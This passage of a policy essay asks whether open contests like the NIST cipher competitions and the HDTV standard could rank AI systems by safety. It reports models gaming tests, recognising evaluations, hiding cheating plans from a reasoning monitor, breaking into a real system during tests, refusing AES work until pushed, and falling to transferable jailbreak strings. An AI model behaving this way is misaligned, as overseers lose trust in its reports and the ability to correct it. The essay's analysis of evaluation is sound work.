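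Contamination can also happen without any intent to cheat, because models train on enormous quantities of public text in which test questions circulate. Bean and colleagues found that over a third of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that a model has already seen the items. Developers can also misreport their own training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier statement that the company had trained only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The training mixture had also included the public test puzzles. The corrected card gives scores from a separate, restricted set of puzzles that was not part of the training.

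That correction gives evidence for both sides. A careful developer made a mistake about which questions its model had seen, and an outsider could not easily have discovered it. But the restricted set kept the published scores meaningful, which is the usual argument for held-out tests. Re-running an automated test on each new version is also far cheaper than shipping a prototype to Virginia. Keeping questions secret and retesting quickly can therefore solve much of this problem for capability tests. Behavior tests are harder to keep fresh, because a model can learn what a safety test looks like without having seen the particular questions.

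### What a careful outside review could conclude

No single test can show how safe an AI system is, so developers combine many kinds of evidence into an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for the danger that its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards are likely to limit the harm from some of the remaining threats. Anthropic listed four limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

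METR reviewed that part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic gave METR but withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

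The review shows that outside experts with good access can test an argument, find its weak steps and correct the impression that a public document gives. But METR could offer only a best guess about the risk, not a reliable number. Its reassurance depended mostly on what the models could not yet do, so that reassurance will need new grounds as the models improve.

A safety review can miss a serious incident that is already in the developer's records. In March 2026 METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its users or developer, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Months later Anthropic discovered that an early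 version of the model had broken into a real system in January, during one of the misconfigured hacking tests. METR's statement was accurate, because the break-in did not happen in public use, but neither METR nor Anthropic had known about it at the time of the review. By September Anthropic had raised its own rating of the risk from very low to low, citing the recent incidents.

Experts also disagree about where the thresholds lie. Mowshowitz, a writer who analyzes each system card in detail, tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment in Mythos 5.2. He disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up such research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. He complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel, though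 he thinks most of the decisions are good. The Special Panel also worked without minimum scores, but its members compared five systems using the same measurements, while METR was judging one company's argument about its own models. Another developer would make different claims and support them with different tests, so a government could not tell from two ratings of "low" which developer's models were safer.

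## Can a contest choose for a property that no test measures directly?

NIST, the agency that houses the American AI testing center, has chosen several encryption standards by open contest, even though no test can measure how well a cipher will withstand an attack that nobody has thought of yet. It invited outsiders to attack the entries, for years if necessary, and dropped the ones that broke.

### The Advanced Encryption Standard

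A cipher scrambles data so that only someone with the secret key can read it. In January 1997 NIST announced that it wanted a new cipher for government use, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It drew up its criteria from public comments and an open workshop, then issued a formal call for candidates in September. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001), NIST's final account of the contest, lists the requirements. A candidate had to encrypt data in 128-bit blocks and accept keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Its designers had to publish it and let anyone in the world use it without royalties. Security counted most, ahead of speed, memory use, licensing, and qualities such as flexibility and simplicity.

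In August 1998 NIST accepted 15 designs from teams in twelve countries and asked the public to look for weaknesses. Nearly 200 researchers discussed them in Rome in March 1999, according to Dworkin (1999). In August 1999 NIST named five finalists: MARS from IBM, RC6 from RSA Laboratories, Rijndael from the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, Serpent from researchers in Britain, Israel and the United States, and Twofish from an American team. In the second round NIST received 37 conference papers and 136 sets of comments, and it posted all of them.

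The entrants were among the most effective attackers. Daemen and Rijmen published an attack on a shortened version of their own cipher, Rijndael. Members of the Twofish team co-wrote the attacks that reached the most rounds of Rijndael, Serpent and MARS, and one of Serpent's designers co-wrote the attack that reached the most rounds of RC6. The Twofish team also publicly explained why an attack it had reported on its own cipher did not work.

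NIST did run one test that resembled a laboratory measurement. It checked whether each cipher's output looked random, as good encryption should. All five ciphers passed, but so did much shorter versions of them. Rijndael's output looked random after three repetitions of its basic step, although attackers could break versions with six or seven. A cipher could therefore pass the test and still be insecure.

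### Security margin

Each finalist repeated a scrambling step, called a round, many times. Cryptanalysts, who try to break ciphers, remove some of the rounds, break what is left, and then add rounds back until the attack fails. The security margin is the gap between the most rounds anyone has broken and the number the full cipher uses. NIST's report gives these figures for attacks known in 2000.

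| Finalist | Rounds used | Most rounds attacked | NIST's view of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 16 core rounds, plus 16 simpler mixing rounds | 11 core rounds, with the mixing rounds removed | High |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 10 | 7 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 192-bit key | 12 | 7 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 256-bit key | 14 | 9 | Adequate |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | High |
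| Twofish | 16 | 6 | High |

One proposal was to divide the number of rounds a cipher used by the number that had been attacked and call the result a safety factor. Serpent would have scored about 3.6, Twofish 2.7 and Rijndael, with its shortest key, 1.4. NIST declined to rely on any such number because a round of one cipher can do twice the work of a round of another. The attacks also required very different resources. The attack on seven rounds of Rijndael with a 128-bit key needed nearly every possible block of data and its encrypted form. And a cipher that looks easy to analyze attracts more attackers, so its margin shrinks faster than that of a cipher nobody has studied. Nechvatal and colleagues admit that judging the security of an unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork".

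NIST also considered scoring every candidate on every criterion, but gave up the idea because many criteria were subjective and the public could not agree on weights. The same difficulty had stopped the television panel seven years earlier. NIST refused requests to add rounds to Rijndael and RC6, partly because nobody agreed on how many to add and partly because much of the published analysis would no longer have applied.

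NIST hardly mentioned security in its written reasons for choosing Rijndael in October 2000. Rijndael ran fast on almost every kind of hardware, needed little memory, switched keys quickly, and was among the easiest to protect against an attacker who measures a device's timing or power use. NIST thought all five finalists were secure enough and said that any of them could have served. Security was thus a minimum that every entry had to meet, and properties that engineers could measure decided among the entries that met it. A buyer who cared only about security might well have picked Serpent.

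### The post-quantum contest and SIKE

A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break the methods that computers now use to agree on secret keys and to sign messages. In 2016 NIST called for replacements that would resist such a machine. NIST calls the process "competition-like" because it planned from the start to choose more than one scheme. These schemes are harder to judge than AES was because their security depends on mathematical problems that researchers have studied for much less time.

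SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on a key, grew out of a 2011 method called SIDH. NIST advanced it to the fourth round on July 5, 2022, and by July 30 two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium had broken it in a paper. Without a quantum computer, their attack recovered a key at the lowest security level in about 62 minutes on a single processor core, according to The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*. The attack took roughly 2, 8 and 20 hours at the higher levels and solved a $50,000 Microsoft challenge in under five minutes, as Sutherland (2022) reported in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*. The final version of their paper, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, cut the time for the lowest level to about ten minutes.

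The weakness was in the extra information that SIDH made public. Each party started from a known elliptic curve, a type of curve widely used in cryptography, and followed a secret mathematical map to a new curve, which it published. Recovering the map from the curves alone looked infeasible. But for both parties to arrive at the same key, each also had to publish where its map sent certain points. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) showed how to recover the map from those points, using a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. The points had been public for eleven years. Some earlier attacks had worked only on unusual versions of SIDH, which was the same kind of warning that a reduced-round attack gives.

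The contest has since produced three standards, which NIST published in August 2024, according to its page *PQC Standardization Process* (2017): ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. A fourth, based on a signature scheme called FALCON, was still in development in June 2026. ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FALCON all rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Because one mathematical discovery could weaken them all, NIST added HQC, a key-agreement scheme based on different mathematics, in March 2025 to "augment and diversify" its choices (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, *Status Report on the Fourth Round*, 2025). The finished HQC standard was expected in 2027, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm*. NIST also opened a separate call for more signature schemes in 2022, and nine candidates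 reached the third round in May 2026.

### What AI attackers have found

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a previously unexploited symmetry in the lattice used by HAWK, one of those nine. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing, with occasional direction from a researcher who was not a specialist in lattices. Its attack reduced the work of finding a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) puts the expected running time at three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, and its short keys were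 much of its appeal.

The same model sped up an attack on AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is impractical because it works on only seven of the ten rounds and requires 2^105 encrypted blocks of the attacker's choosing. Attacks had already reached seven rounds by 2000, though they needed far more data. This line of attack has not got past seven rounds in the 25 years since, even with AI cryptanalysts, which is good evidence that NIST's judgment of "adequate" was sound.

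On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a way for a quantum computer to attack two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations. Finding a 128-bit AES key by brute force takes about 2^127 operations on average, so the attack has no practical use, though researchers may improve it. NIST reviewed the work and says it is still confident in the standards (NIST, 2026).

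Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on December 2, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the findings are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they affect any system that a contest chose.

### What takes the place of measurement

NIST relied on a record of failed attacks instead of a measurement. Dustin Moody, who leads its post-quantum work, told Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, that every round so far had removed at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws. The contest existed to find such flaws before anyone depended on a scheme, and NIST had not standardized SIKE when it was broken, though the break can be read as a failure because NIST had promoted SIKE less than four weeks earlier.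 Eleven years of scrutiny did not protect SIDH, and two years did not protect HAWK. The time a scheme has survived is evidence of its security only to the extent that capable people spent that time attacking it.

Attackers had good reasons to make the effort. Breaking a rival's cipher removed a competitor and earned a publication, and the result was easy to trust because others could check it. Anyone can generate a HAWK key and see whether Anthropic's code recovers it, but the AES attack takes too much computation to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

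Simple designs made the search for weaknesses more productive. NIST thought the simple structures of Rijndael and Serpent had probably helped people analyze them, and noted criticism that the complexity of MARS and Twofish had made them harder to analyze. An unbroken simple cipher is more reassuring than an unbroken complicated one, because attackers spent less of their effort on understanding how it works and had more left for trying to break it.

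Between the contests, NIST became more willing to have backup algorithms. In 2000 it refused to name a backup for AES. Vendors expected customers to require the backup as well, other approved ciphers existed, and nobody could know whether a future breakthrough against AES would also break the backup. By 2025 NIST had a backup for ML-KEM and was looking for alternatives to its lattice signatures. Industry has also guarded against a failure of ML-KEM. About 70 percent of browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older method that is still secure against today's computers.

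### Which parts carry over to AI systems

Rijndael's round consists of four steps that a student can write down, whereas a large AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Cryptanalysts can weaken a cipher in a controlled way, by removing rounds, and see how the difficulty of an attack grows with each round. AI testers have no equivalent, because a smaller model is a different model. At best, they can record the effort an attack takes, in attempts, hours or money. That number is useful but can mislead. The figure of 2^64 for HAWK measured the work required by the best attack known, and it held only until somebody found a better one.

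The rule for elimination would also have to change. A cipher is eliminated once someone finds a practical break, and most serious entries survive. AI models fail to varying degrees, and a common jailbreak sometimes worked even on the American models in the US center's first report on DeepSeek. Disqualifying every entrant that failed against one attack would probably leave none. An AI contest would need a threshold for how damaging or how frequent successful attacks may be, and someone would have to defend that threshold as a policy choice.

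Secrecy is an easier obstacle to overcome. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key, so publishing the design does not weaken it. AI developers treat a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, as their most valuable property, and publishing them would let anyone remove the safeguards. Outsiders who can only send requests to a model will miss weaknesses that its developer could find. A contest could still give selected attackers deep access under confidentiality terms. It would lose some of the AES contest's strength, because NIST did not have to guess in advance who the best attackers would be.

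Publishing an attack on HAWK endangered nobody because nobody was using it, but publishing a working jailbreak for a popular model helps criminals the same day, and the jailbreak may also work on other companies' models. Publishing attacks now poses a similar problem in cryptography. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June, a month before the public, and consulted government and industry before releasing its results. Organizers of an AI contest could likewise give the details to the developer first and publish the number and severity of successful attacks. Readers would then have to trust the organizers' count, which AES observers never had to do.

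The worst mismatch is time. The AES contest took three years from the formal call to the choice, and the winner is still in use. An AI model may have a successor in ten weeks, and the successor needs its own evidence, as any new design would. NIST would not even add rounds to a cipher that had already been analyzed. AI attackers may narrow the gap, as the 60 hours spent on HAWK suggest, but checking their claims is still slow. They can also misjudge what is worth trying. Claude at first refused to work seriously on AES because it assumed that improvement was impossible, and a researcher had to push it to continue. A long contest makes more sense for parts that outlast a single model, such as a method of filtering requests or of keeping an agent inside its sandbox, if testers recheck the method on each new model.

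The practices that transfer best to AI are those that depend least on the nature of a cipher. A government can publish its requirements before it sees the entries, reward people, including entrants, for breaking them, and give written reasons for its choice. It can keep a second supplier in reserve, although two models trained on similar data with similar methods may share a weakness, as lattice schemes might. It can also withdraw approval when an attack succeeds. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can stop offering it within hours, but copies of a downloadable model stay in circulation.

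Adversarial scrutiny suits some kinds of safety better than others. Resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking resembles the security of a cipher, because both involve a person trying to make the system fail. But a model can deceive its user or overstep its instructions on an ordinary task without any attacker. Years of failed attacks on a cipher are evidence of how it will perform in use. A clean record is weaker evidence if the model often recognizes signs that it is being tested, however many people contributed to the record.

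## What would make AI developers enter a contest, and build safer systems for it?

The television companies entered the FCC's contest for money. By 1990 the American entrants had each spent between $2 million and $100 million on development, and every entrant also paid $175,000 for testing. They accepted the cost because the FCC could make one design the only lawful way to broadcast high-definition television, and anyone who made a set to receive it would need to license the winner's patents. The Los Angeles Times (1993) wrote that "huge royalty payments" were at stake.

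No law reserves the AI market for one system, so a government that wanted developers to compete on safety would have to offer a different prize. It would also have to prevent a system that only looked safe from winning.

### How good a prize was the standard?

*Standard Setting in High-Definition Television* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1992) examined what the winner stood to gain while the laboratories were still testing. Industry sources expected royalties of perhaps $20 a set, less than 1 percent of the likely price. At ten million sets a year, that would have come to $200 million annually. The FCC had no legal power to make a company license its patents, but the entrants had agreed to license theirs to everyone on reasonable terms. The winner would also have a head start in making its own system and could keep some of its know-how secret.

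Farrell and Shapiro judged the prize by how much a company's entry adds. The winner's entry adds the difference in value between its design and the second-best, which the country would otherwise have used. If the two designs are worth $10 billion and $9.8 billion to the country, the winner has added $200 million, and a prize of that size gives it the right incentive to enter. But royalties and know-how are worth about the same whether the winner leads by a little or a lot, so the prize is too large after a close contest and too small after a lopsided one. They expected a close contest, so they thought modest royalties were sensible. The Special Panel's failure to separate the four digital systems suggests they were right that the contest would be close.

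A prize for the winner alone also gives nothing to losers who improve the field. General Instrument's entry pushed its rivals to adopt digital designs, and the company would have earned nothing for that if it had lost. The merger gave it a share, but NHK, which had first drawn serious attention to high definition, got no explicit reward.

Considerations other than quality can weaken the incentive to build a better system. Until June 1990, according to Farrell and Shapiro, Zenith apparently expected to win because it was the last American maker of television sets. An AI contest that favored domestic companies could make them complacent in the same way.

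Deals between entrants can also weaken the incentive to improve a design. By February 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TECHNOLOGY & TELECOMMUNICATIONS*, General Instrument and MIT had agreed to work with Zenith and AT&T. It is unclear whether that agreement split the royalties, but a split would reduce what each partner gains from improving. If two partners have chances p and q of winning a prize R and will share it equally whichever of them wins, each can expect (p + q)R/2. A partner that improves its design and takes some of the other's chance of winning gains nothing, because p + q stays the same. If it takes that chance from an outsider, it gains half of what it would have gained alone.

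The agreement did not end the partners' rivalry, and they still argued in public that month over whose system was best. The Los Angeles Times reported that the groups had been fighting for royalties worth billions of dollars, but that disagreements over technical design prolonged the talks, so money does not seem to have been the main obstacle to the full merger. After the merger, the members licensed their own patents. MIT charged $1 to $1.50 for many consumer products, according to MIT News.

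### What could a government offer AI developers?

A purchase contract is the closest substitute for the broadcast standard as a prize. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it did not have to choose one winner. The following month OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for a dollar. The companies evidently wanted the government as a customer for more than the immediate revenue, which suggests that even a modest contract could attract entrants to a safety contest.

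A close runner-up also gives the buyer bargaining power. Farrell and Shapiro describe a standards organization that got the winner to lower its proposed royalties by threatening to switch to the second-best technology. A government could press a developer for better safeguards in the same way if it had another supplier it was willing to use.

Permission to operate in a sensitive field would be worth more than a contract in some markets and nothing in others. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices that contain AI and decides on each one separately, and a developer cannot lawfully sell such a device without its permission. Most uses of AI need no permission, so a government would have to restrict a use before it could offer access as a reward. Permission also gives a developer no reason to do better than the minimum result required to get it.

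Liability relief has an American precedent. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, companies can submit anti-terrorism products to the Department of Homeland Security for review, and approved sellers have limited liability for claims arising from a terrorist attack. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 bill, proposed to protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed more about their models. But relief is worth most to the developer with the most dangerous product, and it weakens the developer's incentive to keep fixing faults after approval.

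Farrell and Shapiro's analysis also explains why that matters. The FCC could test picture quality but not the future cost of a television set, and every entrant had an interest in claiming that its own would be cheap. They showed that, in theory, a government can get honest claims through the way it chooses and pays the winner. It picks the system with the greatest benefit after subtracting the claimed cost. It then pays the winner the full benefit minus the net benefit that the runner-up would have provided, and the winner bears its own production costs.

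Suppose every system offers a benefit of 100. Company A has a true cost of 60, for a net benefit of 40, and company B has a true cost of 70, for a net benefit of 30. If both tell the truth, A wins, is paid 100 minus B's net benefit of 30, and makes a profit of 10. If a third company with a true cost of 75 claims a cost of 55, it wins, is paid 100 minus A's net benefit of 40, and loses 15, whereas it would have lost nothing by telling the truth.

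The economists did not recommend this to the FCC, because the government would have to know how much consumers valued each system and would run a deficit. But the principle applies to AI developers, who know things about their models that outside testers may miss, such as odd behavior during training. Exaggerating a model's safety becomes expensive if the developer has to pay when an undisclosed fault causes harm, and liability relief removes that cost.

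Cash prizes appeal mainly to smaller organizations. In August 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency finished its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. The winning team, led by Georgia Tech, received $4 million. The runners-up were security companies, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supported the contest by providing access to their models. A few million dollars matters much more to a university team than to a company that spends billions on computing. A prize could therefore pay for better safety tools, but it would probably not bring the largest developers into a contest against one another.

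A public rating does not need the developers' consent. The US highway safety agency buys the cars it crash-tests and has published the results since the late 1970s. An AI testing body can likewise pay for access to a released model, much as the US center has tested Chinese models without inviting their makers. But a rating cannot cover a model before its release, and it changes developers' behavior only if customers take it into account. Combining a rating with a contract would solve part of the problem, because the rating would cover every released system and the contract would give developers a reason to help testers examine their systems more closely.

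### Can governments make developers take part?

In the United States, developers take part in federal testing voluntarily. President Trump's order of June 2026 gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials finished the details of the tests days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The companies may cooperate because they want good relations with a government that could regulate them after the next incident.

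Under the order, "trusted partners", including companies that run critical infrastructure, also get early access to the most advanced models. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order has no public criteria for choosing them. The federation also criticizes letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. As a remedy, it proposes using federally funded research centers as outside assessors, since they do not depend on AI developers for money.

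Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. The Department of Energy would have run the tests, and developers could not have deployed an advanced system without taking part. The bill had not become law when the White House chose the voluntary approach. State legislators have also moved toward disclosure. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required large developers to take specific safety measures and undergo audits. In 2025, he signed a milder one that requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

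Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or when it wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole European Union. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

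| | US framework of 2026 | Proposed US act of 2025 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers cooperate with government tests? | No | Yes | Yes, when the AI Office asks |
| Can the government keep a model off the market? | No | Yes | Yes, it can order restriction or withdrawal |
| Fine for refusing | None | At least $1 million a day | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
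| Purpose | Measure hacking ability | Assess dangers before deployment | Check compliance and investigate serious risks |

None of the three provides for ranking developers by safety. The AI Office could in principle run the same tests on several models, but it must protect trade secrets, and publishing a ranking would go beyond the purposes for which it can demand access. The FCC did not need such powers for the television contest because it controlled the airwaves. A company could stay out of the tests, but then its design could not be adopted.

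### How developers could win without being safer

AI developers already compete for places on public rankings, but this competition can go wrong. On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how some companies tested many private versions of a model there and published only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

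If a developer tests 27 equally good versions and reports only the best result, that result will, by chance, be about two standard errors above the true score on average. A developer can also show voters a version it never releases. Meta reached second place with an experimental version of a Llama 4 model tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later placed 32nd.

The large companies also got more of the site's data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. To see how much this mattered, they trained a model on differing amounts of Arena data. With the largest amount, it won 49.9 percent of comparisons on a test resembling the Arena, up from 23.5 percent with none. The model did not improve on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so it had mostly learned what Arena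 voters like. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper and said that a developer who chose to submit fewer versions was not being treated unfairly. Even if access was fair, the published scores are still biased.

Developers can game a measure in the opposite direction when a high score brings restrictions. In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

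perplexity = e^(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next, and N is the number of predictions. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it far more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would not prevent those gains. Kaplan works for a competitor that the limits would also bind, so he has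 an interest in which measure is chosen, but his objection can be checked by comparing models' perplexity with their results on other tests.

A developer can raise its safety score without making its system safer. In an invented example, a developer has 100 units of effort. Each unit spent on the underlying problem raises both the score and the system's real safety by one point. Each unit spent rehearsing situations like those in the test raises the score by three points and doesn't improve real safety. A developer who cares only about winning will spend all 100 units on rehearsal, gain 300 points, and sell a system as dangerous as before. That developer has a reason to work on the underlying problem instead only if rehearsal raises the score by less than one point per unit.

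Some ways of raising a safety score can make a system harder to oversee. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making a program pass its checks without doing the work. The model often wrote out its plan to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading its reasoning. When the researchers penalized the model strongly for those plans, it learned to stop writing them down but kept cheating. A contest that scored systems by how rarely the second model flagged cheating would have rated the retrained model as safer.

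The people who pay for a contest can also influence how fast it runs. Farrell and Shapiro calculated that a few million dollars more would have let the laboratories test at least two television systems at a time and finish in about three months. They took the failure to spend it as a sign that broadcasters, who helped fund the testing, were in no hurry to adopt an expensive service that would bring them little extra revenue. The Advisory Committee blamed a shortage of equipment and space, and both explanations may be true. AI companies that funded a safety contest might also prefer a slow one, because a good result would keep helping their sales until the next round.

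Rivals can provide some protection against cheating, because each has a reason to expose the others. But they have just as much reason to exploit an honest mistake. Wiley told TV Tech that engineers from the first company in the laboratory had their own system tested improperly, and that the other companies wanted it thrown out. He gave the company a second chance and took "all sorts of heat" for it.

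### Do gamed targets still help?

The best argument for a contest despite all this is that television companies also designed their systems to do well in the tests, and television improved. The merged system needed less signal than any of its predecessors, regardless of whether its engineers cared about viewers or about winning.

The argument works for signal strength because improving the score and improving the broadcast were nearly the same task. An engineer could not make a receiver pass a noise test without making it better at receiving noisy signals. Where a measure was missing or weak, the contest helped much less. The committee set no target for tolerating echoes alone, and many early sets worked badly indoors. Farrell and Shapiro warned in 1992 that the process would favor quality over cost because testers could measure only quality. They doubted that many Americans would have high-definition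 television before 2000. The first sets cost several thousand dollars in 1998, and few households had one by the end of the decade. The cost of large screens probably limited sales more than the chosen standard did, so this only partly confirms their warning.

For AI, the argument is strongest when a test closely resembles the real harm. If a developer trains an agent to ignore malicious instructions hidden in thousands of varied emails, the agent will probably handle many real emails better too, even if the developer did it only for the score. The argument is weak for qualities such as honesty, because a model can learn what an honest answer looks like in a test without becoming more honest elsewhere. A government can check whether the gains hold in situations the developer did not train for, and if they do, the developer's motives matter little.

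### Would AI laboratories form a Grand Alliance?

A contest can also lead the competitors to combine. The economist Roger Noll, commenting on Farrell and Shapiro in 1992, suggested that the television race might be the first stage of a process that ended in a consortium or cartel. He noted that the National Aerospace Plane, a government project to build a hypersonic aircraft, had started as a competition and turned into a consortium of all the original participants. Noll offered this as one of several conjectures and expected the television consortium to work on cheaper manufacturing. The companies did form a consortium in 1993, but for a different purpose.

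AI companies have less reason to merge their products than the television companies did. The television companies were competing to supply one standard, and most of them could still sell equipment after pooling their designs. AI companies can all stay in the market, and each wants its model to be better than the rest. Their models are also harder to combine. Engineers could connect one television company's transmission method to another's compression because each did a separate job. A model's good and bad habits come from its whole training, so nobody can take the honesty out of one model and put it into another.

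The methods around the model are easier to share, including tests, filters, monitoring tools and records of successful attacks. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Each company learned about weaknesses it had missed or treated as less important in its own tests. Developers lose little by sharing these methods, because customers rarely choose a model for the quality of its tests.

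Pooling can also give companies an excuse to stop competing on safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies had shared patents since the 1950s, and the government alleged that they had also agreed not to install the equipment ahead of one another. They settled the case without a trial and without admitting wrongdoing. The carmakers had a reason to delay because pollution controls added cost without attracting customers, which may also be true of some AI safeguards.

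US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, but it treats research alliances more leniently. A 1984 law, which Congress extended to joint production two weeks after the Grand Alliance formed, requires courts to weigh a joint venture's benefits against its harms and reduces the damages that registered ventures can face. Sharing test methods would probably be safe under these rules. An agreement among leading laboratories to hold back more capable models, as Altman and Brockman proposed, would be legally riskier because it would limit the quality of what competitors sell. A government that wanted such an agreement would do better to authorize it explicitly than to leave companies unsure whether it is legal.

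Even a lawful alliance could spread one flaw to every system. If four developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of overlooking a disastrous flaw, an average of 0.4 of the four systems will have one, and the chance that all four do is 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent. If the developers instead share a safety design with a 5 percent chance of such a flaw, the average falls to 0.2 systems, but the chance that all four have it rises to 5 percent, 500 times as high. Which arrangement is better depends on whether the country could cope with losing every system at once.

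The real gap is smaller, because models from different developers can share weaknesses. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes strings of odd-looking text tuned to break the safeguards of small open models. Similar strings also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not access, succeeding on more than 80 percent of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 but only about 2 percent of those to Claude 2. The difference between developers kept one attack from working everywhere, and a common design could have removed that difference.

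Sharing attack records and tests therefore looks safer than sharing safeguards, because each developer can learn that an attack exists and build its own defense. But if all developers use the same tests, they will tend to overlook whatever the tests leave out, as the television companies did with indoor reception.

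## How could a government trial of rival AI systems be designed?

Suppose a national benefits agency wants an AI agent to help with disability claims. The agent would read each claim, ask the claimant for missing documents and draft a decision for a caseworker to approve. Several companies sell such agents, and the agency has to find out which are safe enough to use and which is the safest. The agency, its trial and systems A, B, C and D are imaginary, but most of the trial's rules come from the television tests or from recent contests and evaluations of AI.

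The closest real contest is in South Korea, where the science ministry is eliminating teams round by round to choose who will build a national AI model with state support. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the second round, which ended in August, gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert review and 25 for users' ratings. Safety was only one of seven areas in a benchmark worth 15 points, but the ministry still ran into many of the problems that the benefits agency would face.

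### The decision and the use

The Advisory Committee took three years to narrow its charter. The benefits agency could instead start by asking only which of the entered systems, if any, it should buy for two years to draft decisions on disability claims.

A television system had one job, but the danger from an AI agent depends on what its owner lets it do, so the agency would also publish a list of permissions. In this trial, the agent may read the claim file and write to the claimant, but it may not refuse a claim, change a payment or open anyone else's records. The agency would then name the failures it fears most and measure how well each system avoids them: recommending refusal for people who qualify, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and exceeding permissions.

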